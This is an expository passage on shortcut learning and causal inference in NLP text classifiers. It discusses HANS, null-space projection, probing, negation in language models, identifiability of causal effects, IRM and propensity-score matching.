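For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that fit it and five that break it, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so a classifier could not reject a hypothesis as absurd. Four classifiers trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly perfect when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it did not, most of their accuracy scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%.

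The MNLI training set favours the lexical overlap shortcut, which is to predict entailment whenever every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that fit this shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A classifier could label these 133 pairs correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation while still using the first.

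Besides overlap, HANS is hard because the classifier has to correctly interpret whatever else distinguishes pairs with the same overlap but different labels. This may be the passive voice, a conditional or an adverb such as "probably". BERT's scores varied with the construction even though the overlap was always complete. It scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object.

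To see how much this matters, Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The table shows the percentage accuracy of classifiers trained on MNLI.

| Model | Test pairs | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 99.2 | 12.9 |
| BERT-base | High-overlap MNLI | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | HANS | 99.9 | 56.2 |
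| RoBERTa-large | High-overlap MNLI | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large looks badly dependent on overlap when tested on HANS but seems to have almost no problem on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to constructions that are common in HANS and rare in MNLI, and they warn against treating a HANS score as a measure of how large the overlap problem is.

The warning is fair, but the MNLI comparison probably makes the models look better than they are, because a hypothesis can meet the 80% threshold and still contain a new word, such as "not", that would often give the answer away. A classifier that was merely confused by passives would also be wrong about both entailed and non-entailed pairs, whereas these classifiers nearly always chose entailment on HANS. McCoy and colleagues' crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI, with 76% accuracy overall, but they did about equally well on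 both kinds of pair. HANS is therefore good evidence that classifiers fall back on overlap when they can't handle a construction, but weaker evidence of how often that happens with ordinary text.

Pairs like those in HANS seem to be rare unless someone sets out to write them. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which still tests on HANS, used a program to rewrite MNLI pairs under various instructions. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites had complete overlap and no entailment.

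Training on HANS-like pairs helps classifiers handle the constructions in HANS, but it may also teach them a new shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 such pairs to MNLI's training data, and most models then did very well on HANS. When the researchers left out the entailed passives but kept passives for which the original shortcut gives the wrong label, BERT scored 0% on the entailed ones. It had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

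### Balanced training data and a change of group

Balancing a dataset on an irrelevant feature removes a correlation that exists only because the dataset is unbalanced. Joshi and colleagues think that balancing on a necessary feature helps instead by giving the classifier more examples of rare combinations. Positive reviews containing "not", for example, often use double negatives or comparisons, which are hard to learn from a few cases.

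To test this, they trained RoBERTa-large on one group of MNLI pairs and tested it on another, with all labels equally common in each group. To study word overlap, they used one group in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise and another in which less than 20% did. To study an irrelevant feature, they added two exclamation marks to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses, 90% of them from neutral pairs, and grouped the pairs by whether they had the marks.

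Accuracy was similar across the two punctuation groups. But models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially on entailments, even though overlap carried no information about the label in training. Joshi and colleagues suggest that high- and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" because "whole" and "entire" mean the same thing here. Inferring "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" requires knowledge of geography.

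If that is right, a model that did not use overlap could also fail this test, because its training data had no problems of the second kind. The experiment shows that we should not expect equal accuracy across groups for a feature like overlap, but it does not measure how much the model relied on overlap.

### Removing a feature from a model's representations

Another approach removes the feature from the vectors that a model computes for each text, without changing the data. For this, Joshi and colleagues used iterative null-space projection, a method from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020).

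1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted feature from the vectors. For a yes/no feature, this gives a direction w.
2. Remove the part of every vector x that lies along w, using x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common answer.

For example, if w is (1, 1) and x is (3, 1), then w·x is 4 and w·w is 2, so x′ is (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). Now w·x′ is zero, so the first classifier gets no information from x′. The vectors that w maps to zero form its null space, which gives the method its name. More rounds are needed because other directions may carry some of the same information.

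Joshi and colleagues applied this method to RoBERTa-large, whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions. They then trained new linear classifiers on the changed vectors, one to predict the feature and one to predict the NLI label. Overlap became hard to detect only after about 300 rounds of removal. At that point, accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment, but less across all pairs. Removing negation also eventually caused a sudden drop in accuracy, while removing the exclamation marks had little effect. They conclude that models combine a necessary feature with others, so removing it destroys the combination.

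The punctuation result supports this, but each round can remove one dimension, so 300 rounds could remove nearly a third of the dimensions, along with any other information stored there. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single well-chosen projection hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and disturbed the rest of the space less. Most of the repeated method's effects came after gender was already hidden. Removing 300 random directions would be a useful comparison for the overlap result.

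The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied it, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%.

*UNMASK* reports a similar drawback for LEACE, a different method of erasing features. With LEACE, accuracy on the entailed half of HANS fell to 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, but it stayed above 97% with every other debiasing method. One would expect this drop if models need overlap to recognise entailment.

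### Why debiased models still encode the feature

Debiasing can make a feature easier to find inside a model. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) discovered this in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's vectors whether a sentence pair had complete overlap. Accuracy is a crude measure of how readily a probe can do this, so they also used compression:

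C = (bits needed to send the labels without the vectors) / (bits needed with them)

The second number is found by training the probe on a first batch of labels, using it to predict the next batch, then training it on that batch too, and so on. The better the probe predicts from little data, the fewer bits the labels need. If 1,000 yes/no labels take 1,000 bits without the vectors and 250 with them, C is 1,000/250, or 4.

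Ordinary BERT had a compression of 3.2 for overlap and scored 38.9% on the matching non-entailed HANS pairs, while one debiased version had a compression of 4.9 and scored 74.0%. Across methods, the models that did better on HANS tended to encode overlap more accessibly. The HANS scores are unstable. The 38.9% had a standard deviation of 18.8 points over five training runs, and ordinary BERT averaged only 9.5% on such pairs in *UNMASK*.

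Joshi and colleagues explain the finding with an artificial task. Each input is a sequence of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000, and the feature is whether the symbol 2 appears. In one version, the label is 1 if the first two symbols are identical, so the presence of 2 is irrelevant. In the other, the label also depends on whether 2 appears, through an exclusive or.

| First two symbols | 2 present | Label if 2 is irrelevant | Label if 2 is necessary |
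|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | No | 1 | 1 |
| Identical | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Different | No | 0 | 0 |
| Different | Yes | 0 | 1 |

They then varied how strongly the 2 correlated with the label in training. When the 2 was irrelevant to the label, it became harder to read out of the model as the correlation weakened. When it was necessary, it stayed easy to read out even with no correlation, because the model could not get the label right without it. Similarly, a model has to register the "not" to understand "not good".

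The results for real text fit this only in part. The table gives compression for RoBERTa-large after ordinary training and four debiasing methods.

| Training | Overlap | Negation | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Group-DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |

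As Joshi and colleagues predict, no debiasing method made overlap or negation harder to read out. The exclamation marks became much harder to read out with subsampling, which discards examples to balance the data, and with Group-DRO, which concentrates on the group where the model does worst. Product of experts, which trains the model alongside a weaker one that has learned the shortcut, made only a small difference. Debiased focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the weaker model gets right, made the exclamation marks slightly easier to read out. A readable feature is therefore poor evidence that debiasing failed, particularly if the task requires the feature.

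### Problems with the definitions

Taken literally, the definition of spuriousness applies to almost every feature. A feature is non-spurious only if it is sufficient in every context, and a writer can nearly always find a context where it isn't. Even "The movie is brilliant" does not make a review positive if it follows "My brother will tell you". Joshi and colleagues admit that the definition may be too strict for language and suggest treating features with a high PS as non-spurious in practice, but they don't say how high. The strict definition is close to Gardner and colleagues' view that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, although PN still distinguishes "not" from "Spielberg".

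PS also depends on the mix of labels in the dataset. Suppose someone adds "not" to hypotheses so that it negates the whole sentence, which turns every entailed hypothesis into a contradiction and leaves every neutral one neutral. In a dataset with 100 entailed and 100 neutral pairs, the PS of "not" for contradiction is 0.5. With 150 entailed and 50 neutral pairs, it is 0.75, although the word means the same thing in both. Joshi and colleagues classify negation as having a low PS, but they measured only PN.

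Both quantities also depend on what the label would have been if the text had been different, which a dataset does not record. Somebody has to label the altered texts, which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge is expensive. They respond that PN and PS are mainly a way of thinking, and that knowledge of the task is often enough to judge whether a feature's PN or PS is high or low. This works well for directors' names and exclamation marks but less well for negation, where the hand counts ranged from 7% to 76% depending on the label. They also concede that the categories do not show how to train a model to handle necessary features.

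### Negation in newer language models

Joshi and colleagues hoped that large language models would do better, because they have seen many constructions and can learn a task from a prompt without a biased training set. In the first results, from *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), larger models did hardly any better on most NLI tests that focus on negation, and the largest often did worse.

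Later work suggests that negation shifts models' answers, but often not enough to make them right. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. The models preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts and 45% to 58% of the negated ones, with errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet in at least 95% of pairs, the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction. Switching off attention in the later layers, which stops them from bringing in information from earlier words, raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. Those figures slightly overstate the improvement because they use the best starting layer for each model. They still indicate that learned associations, such as the one between animals, flying and birds, cause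 part of the problem by overriding the negation.

Commercial models have the same weakness. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%. In the rest, they repeated the original answer, which was now wrong. Across the open-weight models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in the original answer. Yoon and colleagues' analysis of four of these models suggests why. Negation makes the original answer less likely and a particular alternative, such as "Paris", more likely, but "Madrid" can remain the top answer if it started with strong support.

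In NLI, some models seem to combine negation with the rest of the text. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model compares a premise with a claim in two steps. Let m be 1 if both describe the same event and 0 otherwise. Let ρ be +1 if both are affirmative or both are negative, and −1 if only one is negative. The answer depends on the product m × ρ, where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. Under this rule, removing "not" changes the answer if and only if the events match. That would explain why the hand checks found negation important in most contradictions but in few neutral pairs.

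Doan and colleagues tested the rule by copying parts of a model's internal state from one prompt to another. They started with prompts whose events did not match and copied in the part for "same event", the part for "same polarity", or both. In Qwen3-8B, copying both produced the predicted true or false answer in 92% to 98% of cases, and copying only one did so in less than 3%.

The sentences were simple, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", but four of the first seven models tested scored below 60% when the events did not match. On 155 sets of four related MNLI pairs, Qwen3-8B answered 80% of the pairs correctly but got all four right in only 55% of the sets. The rule also gives some wrong answers. For the premise "No one visited PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", it gives "unknown" because their subjects differ, but the claim is false.

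## Why a labelled dataset alone cannot show which features are causal

Whether a feature is causal depends on the labels that edited versions of the texts would have received, and a dataset does not record those labels. Two small models show that no number of examples is enough to infer them without further assumptions.

### Two models, one dataset

Let X be 1 if a text contains a certain word, and let Y be 1 if its label is positive. In model A, half of the texts contain the word, and Y takes the value of X with probability 0.8. In model B, a hidden fair coin C, which could stand for the quality of a film, determines whether the word appears, so X always equals C. Y takes the value of C with probability 0.8. Both models produce the same distribution of X and Y.

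| | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Word present | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Word absent | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Now suppose somebody puts the word into every text. In model A the label follows the word, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.8. In model B the label still follows the coin, which is unaffected:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

A method that uses only the data must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about at least one of them. More examples would make the estimates of the four shares more precise, but the shares are the same in both models. A third model also produces this table. In it, a fair coin sets the label, and the word's presence is then set to match the label with probability 0.8. Inserting the word would leave the share of positive labels at 0.5 in this model too.

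A correlation can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* gives an invented example in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. The drug appears to help because doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only patients with natural resistance to the disease develop.

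These examples are typical. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the results of interventions. The earlier calculation for "Spielberg" avoided this problem only because it assumed a causal graph and used a column recording film quality.

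### If annotators saw only the text

One objection to applying this to text is that an annotator who sees only a comment cannot respond to anything outside it, and the dataset contains the whole comment. There would then be no hidden cause like the coin in model B, which affects the label without passing through the text.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) make a version of this argument in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*. If researchers assign annotators to texts at random, they in effect run a randomised experiment, so nothing outside the text can confound its effect on the label. If people instead chose which posts to label, speakers of a dialect might choose posts in that dialect and also judge them more leniently, which would link dialect to the label through the choice of annotator.

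The argument works well for comments and film-review sentences written by people other than the annotators. Lin and colleagues also apply it to MNLI, where it fits less well because workers wrote each hypothesis to match a given label.

Even where the argument holds, the confounder can be another part of the text. Reviews that mention Spielberg may also contain more praise, so an analyst has to compare texts that differ in the name and agree in everything else. This requires overlap, also called positivity:

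0 < P(X=1 | rest of the text) < 1

To tell from a labelled dataset whether a feature is causal, we need texts that contain the feature and texts that lack it but are otherwise identical. Long texts almost never come in such pairs.

Suppose a dataset contains many copies of just two reviews, "a brilliant, moving film", which is positive, and "a tedious, clumsy film", which is negative. The rule "positive if it contains 'brilliant'" gets every label right, and so does "positive if it contains 'moving'". The two rules give different labels to "a brilliant, clumsy film", but the dataset has no such review.

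The number of possible rules for labelling reviews grows very quickly with the number of words considered. Twenty words that can each be present or absent allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A dataset of 50,000 reviews, the size of the IMDb dataset, can cover at most 4.8% of them. Even if the labels contained no errors, at least 2^998,576 rules would fit every review and differ only on combinations missing from the dataset. Most of these rules are absurd, but excluding them requires an assumption. One such assumption, that each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, would be wrong for "not", because its effect depends on the other words.

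### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study this problem by asking whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Topic and writing level may affect both tone and response time. One way to control for them is to adjust for the whole email, but the text also reveals the email's tone, so the probability that the email is polite, given its text, is always 0 or 1.

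Their solution is to discard the part of the text that reflects only tone. They train a model to predict two response times for each email, one as if it were polite and one as if it were rude. They then compare polite and rude emails that have similar pairs of predictions. This identifies an effect under three conditions:

- The text divides into parts shaped by tone alone, by other properties alone, and by both together, as their causal graph assumes.
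- Once the part shaped by tone alone is gone, what remains is compatible with either tone.
- Readers always perceive the tone that the writer intended.

An analyst can check the second condition from the data if the predictions are accurate. Checking the other two requires knowledge of how people write and read. The third condition fails when an annotator misreads a dialect, as can happen with "I saw his ass yesterday".

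An analyst can also replace the rest of the text with a summary, such as a vector from a language model. Lin and colleagues show that a more detailed summary leaves out less of what affects the label, but also makes it easier to predict whether the feature is present, which weakens overlap. One common estimator weights each text that has the feature by 1 / P(feature | summary), so a text with a 1% chance of having it counts 100 times, and a few such texts can dominate the result.

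The error from language missing in the summary has a limit:

|error| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ is the typical size of the errors in predicting the label, and ν is the typical size of the weights. C_Y and C_D describe how much the missing language could add to predictions of the label and of the weights. Invented numbers for an estimated effect of 0.10 show the trade-off.

| Summary | σ | ν | C_Y × C_D at which the true effect could be zero |
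|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Detailed | 0.3 | 5 | 0.067 |

The detailed summary predicts the label better, but only about half as much missing information would overturn the estimate. The analyst has to choose C_Y and C_D because the dataset cannot show how much the missing language matters. The formula still shows how strong an assumption the conclusion needs.

### Hidden causes when the label came first

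The argument about annotators who see only the text does not apply to label-to-text data. Film reviews with star ratings resemble model B, with the reviewer's unrecorded opinion in place of the coin. SNLI resembles the third model, in which the label comes first.

*Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2018) explains that if a common cause of the feature and the label is unobserved and nothing else is known, no calculation can recover the effect from the feature and label alone. But the text may contain evidence of that cause. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2021) gives the example of studying whether vitamin D deficiency causes a complication of pregnancy. Socioeconomic status may affect both, and although hospital records have no column for it, doctors' notes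 may contain hints. The analyst can adjust for it as usual if the notes reveal it perfectly, but no method will work if they contain no information about it.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. In the invented set of 1,000 reviews, the share of positive reviews was 24 percentage points higher among those that mentioned Spielberg, although the name had no effect after adjusting for film quality. Suppose the dataset doesn't record quality, and a classifier guesses it from the text with random errors. The table shows the gap that remains after adjusting for the guess.

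| Accuracy of the guess | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 24 |
| 80% | 17 |
| 90% | 11 |
| 100% | 0 |

A classifier that is right nine times out of ten still leaves nearly half of the false effect. Real errors are also unlikely to be random. A classifier might use the name "Spielberg" as a sign of a good film, and then its errors would depend on the feature under study. In experiments with artificial text, Wood-Doughty and colleagues found that a more accurate classifier did not necessarily give a better causal estimate.

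### Choosing and measuring a feature

All of this assumes that the analyst knows what the feature is. It could be a word, a phrase or a topic, and the choice can change the estimated effect. Suppose the dataset has four reviews: "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad". Replacing "bad" with "good" turns "very bad" from negative to positive but "not bad" from positive to negative, so the average effect of the word is zero. If the feature is the whole phrase, replacing "very bad" with "very good" always makes the review positive.

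Broader features often come in several versions. Feder and colleagues give the example of changing a text from American to British English. Everybody would change "colors" to "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the feature is spelling or the writer's country. If the versions have different effects, "the effect of British English" is not a single quantity. This violates the consistency assumption, which requires the observed label to be the one that a clearly defined version of the feature would produce.

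An algorithm can find topics or clusters instead, but adding some texts can change how it classifies the others, so one text's measured feature depends on what other people wrote. Feder and colleagues describe a remedy for a similar problem with measured outcomes, which is to develop the categories on one part of the data and estimate effects on another.

Features such as sarcasm or politeness usually need a classifier to detect them. Suppose half of all texts are sarcastic and sarcasm raises the share of negative labels by 50 points. If the classifier misses 20% of the sarcastic texts and wrongly marks 20% of the others as sarcastic, whatever their labels, the observed difference is

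50 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 30 points

Dividing by 0.6 recovers the true figure. Wood-Doughty and colleagues derive a more general correction that allows the error rates to vary with the label and the confounder. To estimate those rates, someone has to check the true values in a sample of texts by hand. The correction is impossible when the classifier is no better than guessing, because the divisor is then zero.

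### Searching for a causal graph

Causal discovery tries to infer a graph from the pattern of independences in the data. One of the best-known methods is the PC algorithm:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either across all examples or among examples that agree on some set of the other variables.
3. Suppose X and Y have no line between them, but each has a line to Z. If Z was not in the set that made X and Y independent, draw arrows from both into Z.
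4. Add any further arrows needed to avoid cycles or extra pairs of arrows meeting at one variable.

In the "Spielberg" data, the second step would remove the line between the name and the verdict. One way to test this is with the partial correlation, which measures how two variables X and Y go together after a linear adjustment for a third, C:

ρ_XY·C = (ρ_XY − ρ_XC × ρ_YC) / √((1 − ρ_XC²)(1 − ρ_YC²))

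The name has a correlation of 0.208 with praise and 0.346 with film quality, and praise has a correlation of 0.6 with quality. Since 0.346 × 0.6 = 0.208, the partial correlation between the name and praise, controlling for quality, is zero. The algorithm gets this right because film quality is among the variables.

With only a word and a label, there is no third variable, so the algorithm would leave the line between them without an arrow. Even three variables may not be enough. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of the seasons, rain and slippery pavements. If the season affects rain and rain makes pavements slippery, then season and slipperiness are independent among days with the same amount of rain. The same would be true if slippery pavements caused rain and rain caused the seasons. We can reject the second graph by common sense, but not from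 the independences, because both graphs imply the same ones.

Researchers often know the order in text-to-label data, because annotators read the words before choosing labels, but it is harder to know which words affect the label. The PC algorithm assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that variables directly connected by an arrow are never independent by coincidence. Negation can violate the second assumption. In Eisenstein's miniature language, "isn't" could reverse every label while appearing equally often in positive and negative sentences. The algorithm would then remove the line between "isn't" and the label, and so miss the word's effect. Balancing a dataset to make negation uninformative creates this situation.

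*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) uses causal discovery to study AI agents that store records of past tasks and consult them later. In the records from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, visiting the fridge first had a correlation of 0.62 with success. The correlation fell to 0.03 after accounting for the type of task, since some tasks involve cooling an object.

The study's appendix describes running the PC algorithm on 1,200 expert attempts with a lot of outside information, although the main text describes building the graph directly from the records. The simulator's rules specify what each action changes, so the researchers added those arrows themselves. They also used the rules to exclude other arrows, and they did not allow later events to cause earlier ones. They then checked suspected correlations by replaying tasks with one variable fixed. They could not replay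 recorded conversations and shopping sessions, so they had a language model rewrite the relevant part.

This is a sensible way to use causal discovery, but film reviews have no rulebook that lists what each word changes. The study also used interventions to establish what the independence tests could not, and it still reports uncertainty where the common cause was hidden.

### Comparing several environments

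Data collected under different conditions, which researchers call environments, is another source of information. For models A and B, suppose a second dataset comes from a place where something has changed.

| Second environment | P(Y=1 given X=1) in A | P(Y=1 given X=1) in B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The word, and in B the coin's "1", is more common | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Writers choose the word differently; in B it matches the coin 75% of the time | 0.80 | 0.65 |

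The last row distinguishes the models because the word becomes weaker evidence only in B. The middle row doesn't distinguish them, so a stable correlation doesn't prove that a feature is causal. The environments have to differ in a way that distinguishes the models, and knowing whether they do requires knowing how the data arose.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) builds this idea into training. It looks for a representation of the text, Φ, for which the same final classifier w is the best one in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and minimises

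Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

R_e is the average loss in environment e. The slope is zero if making all predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce this loss. λ controls how heavily training penalises a nonzero slope.

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested this in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*. In their simplest task, the premise and hypothesis are single letters, and the label depends on whether they match. Because of noise, this genuine feature predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time in training. An extra letter predicts it correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The table compares the best classifier that uses only the genuine feature with one that uses only the extra letter and always has 85% confidence.

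| Feature used | Loss, both environments | Squared slopes, both environments |
|---|---|---|
| Extra letter | 0.845 | 0.015 |
| Matching letters | 1.125 | 0 |

Standard training relies on the extra letter because that gives a lower loss. Once λ exceeds about 19, the penalty makes matching letters the better option. In the experiment, standard training scored 85% in training and 0% on a test where the extra letter was always wrong and the labels had no noise. IRM scored 75% in training and 100% on the test. These results resemble IRM's original demonstration with coloured digits, in which IRM scored 66.9% and standard training scored 17%, according to *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020).

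### IRM on real sentences

IRM's advantage shrank when Dranker and colleagues tested it on real sentences. They added a marker to SNLI hypotheses that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, then trained BERT. When every marker in the test set pointed to the wrong label, standard training scored 79.2% and IRM scored 83.5%. A model trained without markers scored 88.9%, so IRM recovered less than half of the drop.

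They then studied cues that were already in the data. They used a hypothesis-only model to find SNLI examples in which the hypothesis suggested the right or wrong label, and a similar model to do the same for word overlap in MNLI. From these groups they built environments in which the cue suggested the right label for 70% and 90% of the examples with a strong cue. The table gives accuracy for SNLI and F1 for MNLI, both as percentages.

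| Test examples | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, cue right | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| SNLI, no strong cue | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| SNLI, cue wrong | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| MNLI, cue right | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| MNLI, no strong cue | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| MNLI, cue wrong | 62.7 | 64.1 |

IRM gained 1.5 to 2.5 points on examples where the cue was wrong, but lost more than that on SNLI examples where the cue was right. The MNLI gain is smaller than the standard deviation between IRM training runs, which was 3.9 points. On HANS, which tests for word-overlap shortcuts, IRM did worse than standard training. In experiments with less training data, some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy.

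Part of the remaining error may come from the examples, since annotators agreed less often about SNLI examples with a wrong cue. But there are also theoretical reasons for caution about invariant risk minimization (IRM). Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can miss the intended invariances even in very simple problems. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions, a solution using only unstable features can satisfy IRM's constraint with a lower loss than the intended solution.

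More recent results are better, though the environments are still artificial. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two professions apart, such as professor and psychologist, using short biographies. The person's gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When they reversed this link in the test data, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% with standard training and 79% with IRM. Accuracy on the hardest pair, attorney and paralegal, rose from 8% to 47%, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

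A strong IRM penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to actors' names inserted in film reviews, but reduced accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. A weaker penalty gave 74.5% accuracy but left most of the sensitivity to the names. Each classifier was again a single layer on top of a frozen language model.

In both studies, the researchers knew which shortcut they wanted to remove and built the environments to expose it. Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM worked better when the shortcut's strength differed more between environments. If the strength doesn't differ, IRM can't detect the shortcut. IRM also worked on film plots, where they assume that the genre causes the words. Under that assumption, the features it kept were stable effects of the label. IRM therefore selects for stability, which helps prediction but doesn't establish causation.

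### Language models as a source of causal knowledge

If causal conclusions need outside knowledge, a language model might supply some of it, such as the fact that directors' names don't express opinions. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly by asking language models which features affect a label and checking the answers against edited, relabelled texts.

*UNMASK* comes closest. Its automated pipeline proposes suspicious patterns, then edits texts to test whether classifiers rely on them. It selected ten patterns in MNLI, including word overlap, negation, absolute terms and hypothesis length. Removing them showed that BERT and RoBERTa both relied on six, and that only BERT relied on another three. The proposals were good guesses about what a classifier might use, but they still needed testing. The edits measured changes in the classifiers' predictions, so the results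 do not show which patterns affect the correct label. The three patterns that only BERT used also show that a dataset does not fully determine which of its correlations a classifier will learn.

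## Estimating a word's effect by matching similar sentences

A labelled dataset rarely contains the same text with and without a given word, but it may contain two similar texts, only one of which has the word. Comparing the labels of such pairs is a form of matching, a method medical researchers use when they cannot assign a treatment at random. They pair each treated patient with a similar untreated one and compare the outcomes. For text, the word is the treatment, the rest of the text corresponds to the patient's other characteristics, and the label is the outcome.

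### Pairing reviews by propensity score

*Feature Selection as Causal Inference* (Paul, 2017) gives the example of restaurant reviews in which "drive-thru" is associated with low ratings. The type of restaurant is a confounder, because fast-food restaurants get worse ratings than others and their reviews mention drive-thrus. Paul uses the other words in the review to account for restaurant type, so the dataset doesn't need a column that records it.

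For each word w, Paul trains a model to estimate a propensity score, which is the probability that a review d contains the word given everything else in it:

e(d) = P(w | all other words in d)

Words like "burger" and "fries" would presumably raise the score for "drive-thru". Each review that contains the word is then paired with one that lacks it but has a similar score. The usual way to compare the labels is McNemar's test, which leaves out pairs with the same label:

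χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

Here a is the number of pairs in which only the review with the word is positive, and b is the number in which only the review without it is positive. If a is 40 and b is 10, the result is 900/50 = 18, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The formula printed in the paper uses different counts, namely the number of negative reviews with the word and the number of positive reviews without it. If every review with the word were negative and every match positive, the two counts would be equal and the result would be zero, even though this is the strongest possible effect. These counts would also favour positive words. In 100 pairs where half of the reviews without the word are positive, a word whose reviews are 90% positive would score 26.7, compared with 11.4 for a word whose reviews are 90% negative. This may only be a misprint, but the five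 top-ranked words for film reviews were all positive ("great", "excellent", "wonderful", "best" and "love"), which is what the printed formula would tend to produce.

Paul compared the method with a chi-squared test, which measures only correlation, on reviews of doctors, films and products. In the doctor reviews, "said" correlated more strongly with negative ratings than "horrible" did, because patients tended to use it when describing problems with office staff. The chi-squared test ranked "said" fifth among all words and matching ranked it tenth, so matching reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

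Paul then trained sentiment classifiers on the top-ranked words and averaged their F1 scores over different numbers of words. Matching raised the average by 0.021 when the test reviews were of the same kind as the training reviews, and by 0.053 when they were of another kind. Most of the second gain came from classifiers trained on film reviews, where the ordinary test did unusually badly. The other classifiers gained 0.011 on average, which weakens the evidence that matching finds words whose meaning carries over to other kinds of review.

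Two reviews can also have similar propensity scores for different reasons. One of Paul's pairs for "said" consists of praise for a busy but friendly doctor (score 0.201) and a complaint about a prescription that never reached the pharmacy (0.196). The reviews were about equally likely to contain "said" but have little else in common.

### Compressing the text before matching

Shan, Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification*, argue that propensity matching works poorly with thousands of features. They compress each text into a short list of numbers, such as the share of the text devoted to each of several topics, and then pair texts with similar lists. They use the same version of McNemar's formula as Paul.

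To test the idea, they generated artificial data in which they knew which feature affected the label. A method succeeded if it ranked this feature above an irrelevant one, so guessing would succeed half the time.

| How examples were paired | Share ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Near-identical "twins" | 0.78 |
| Compressed to 50 dimensions (sparse PCA) | 0.68 |
| Propensity score | 0.55 |
| Compressed to 10 dimensions (sparse PCA) | 0.54 |
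| All features, uncompressed | 0.52 |

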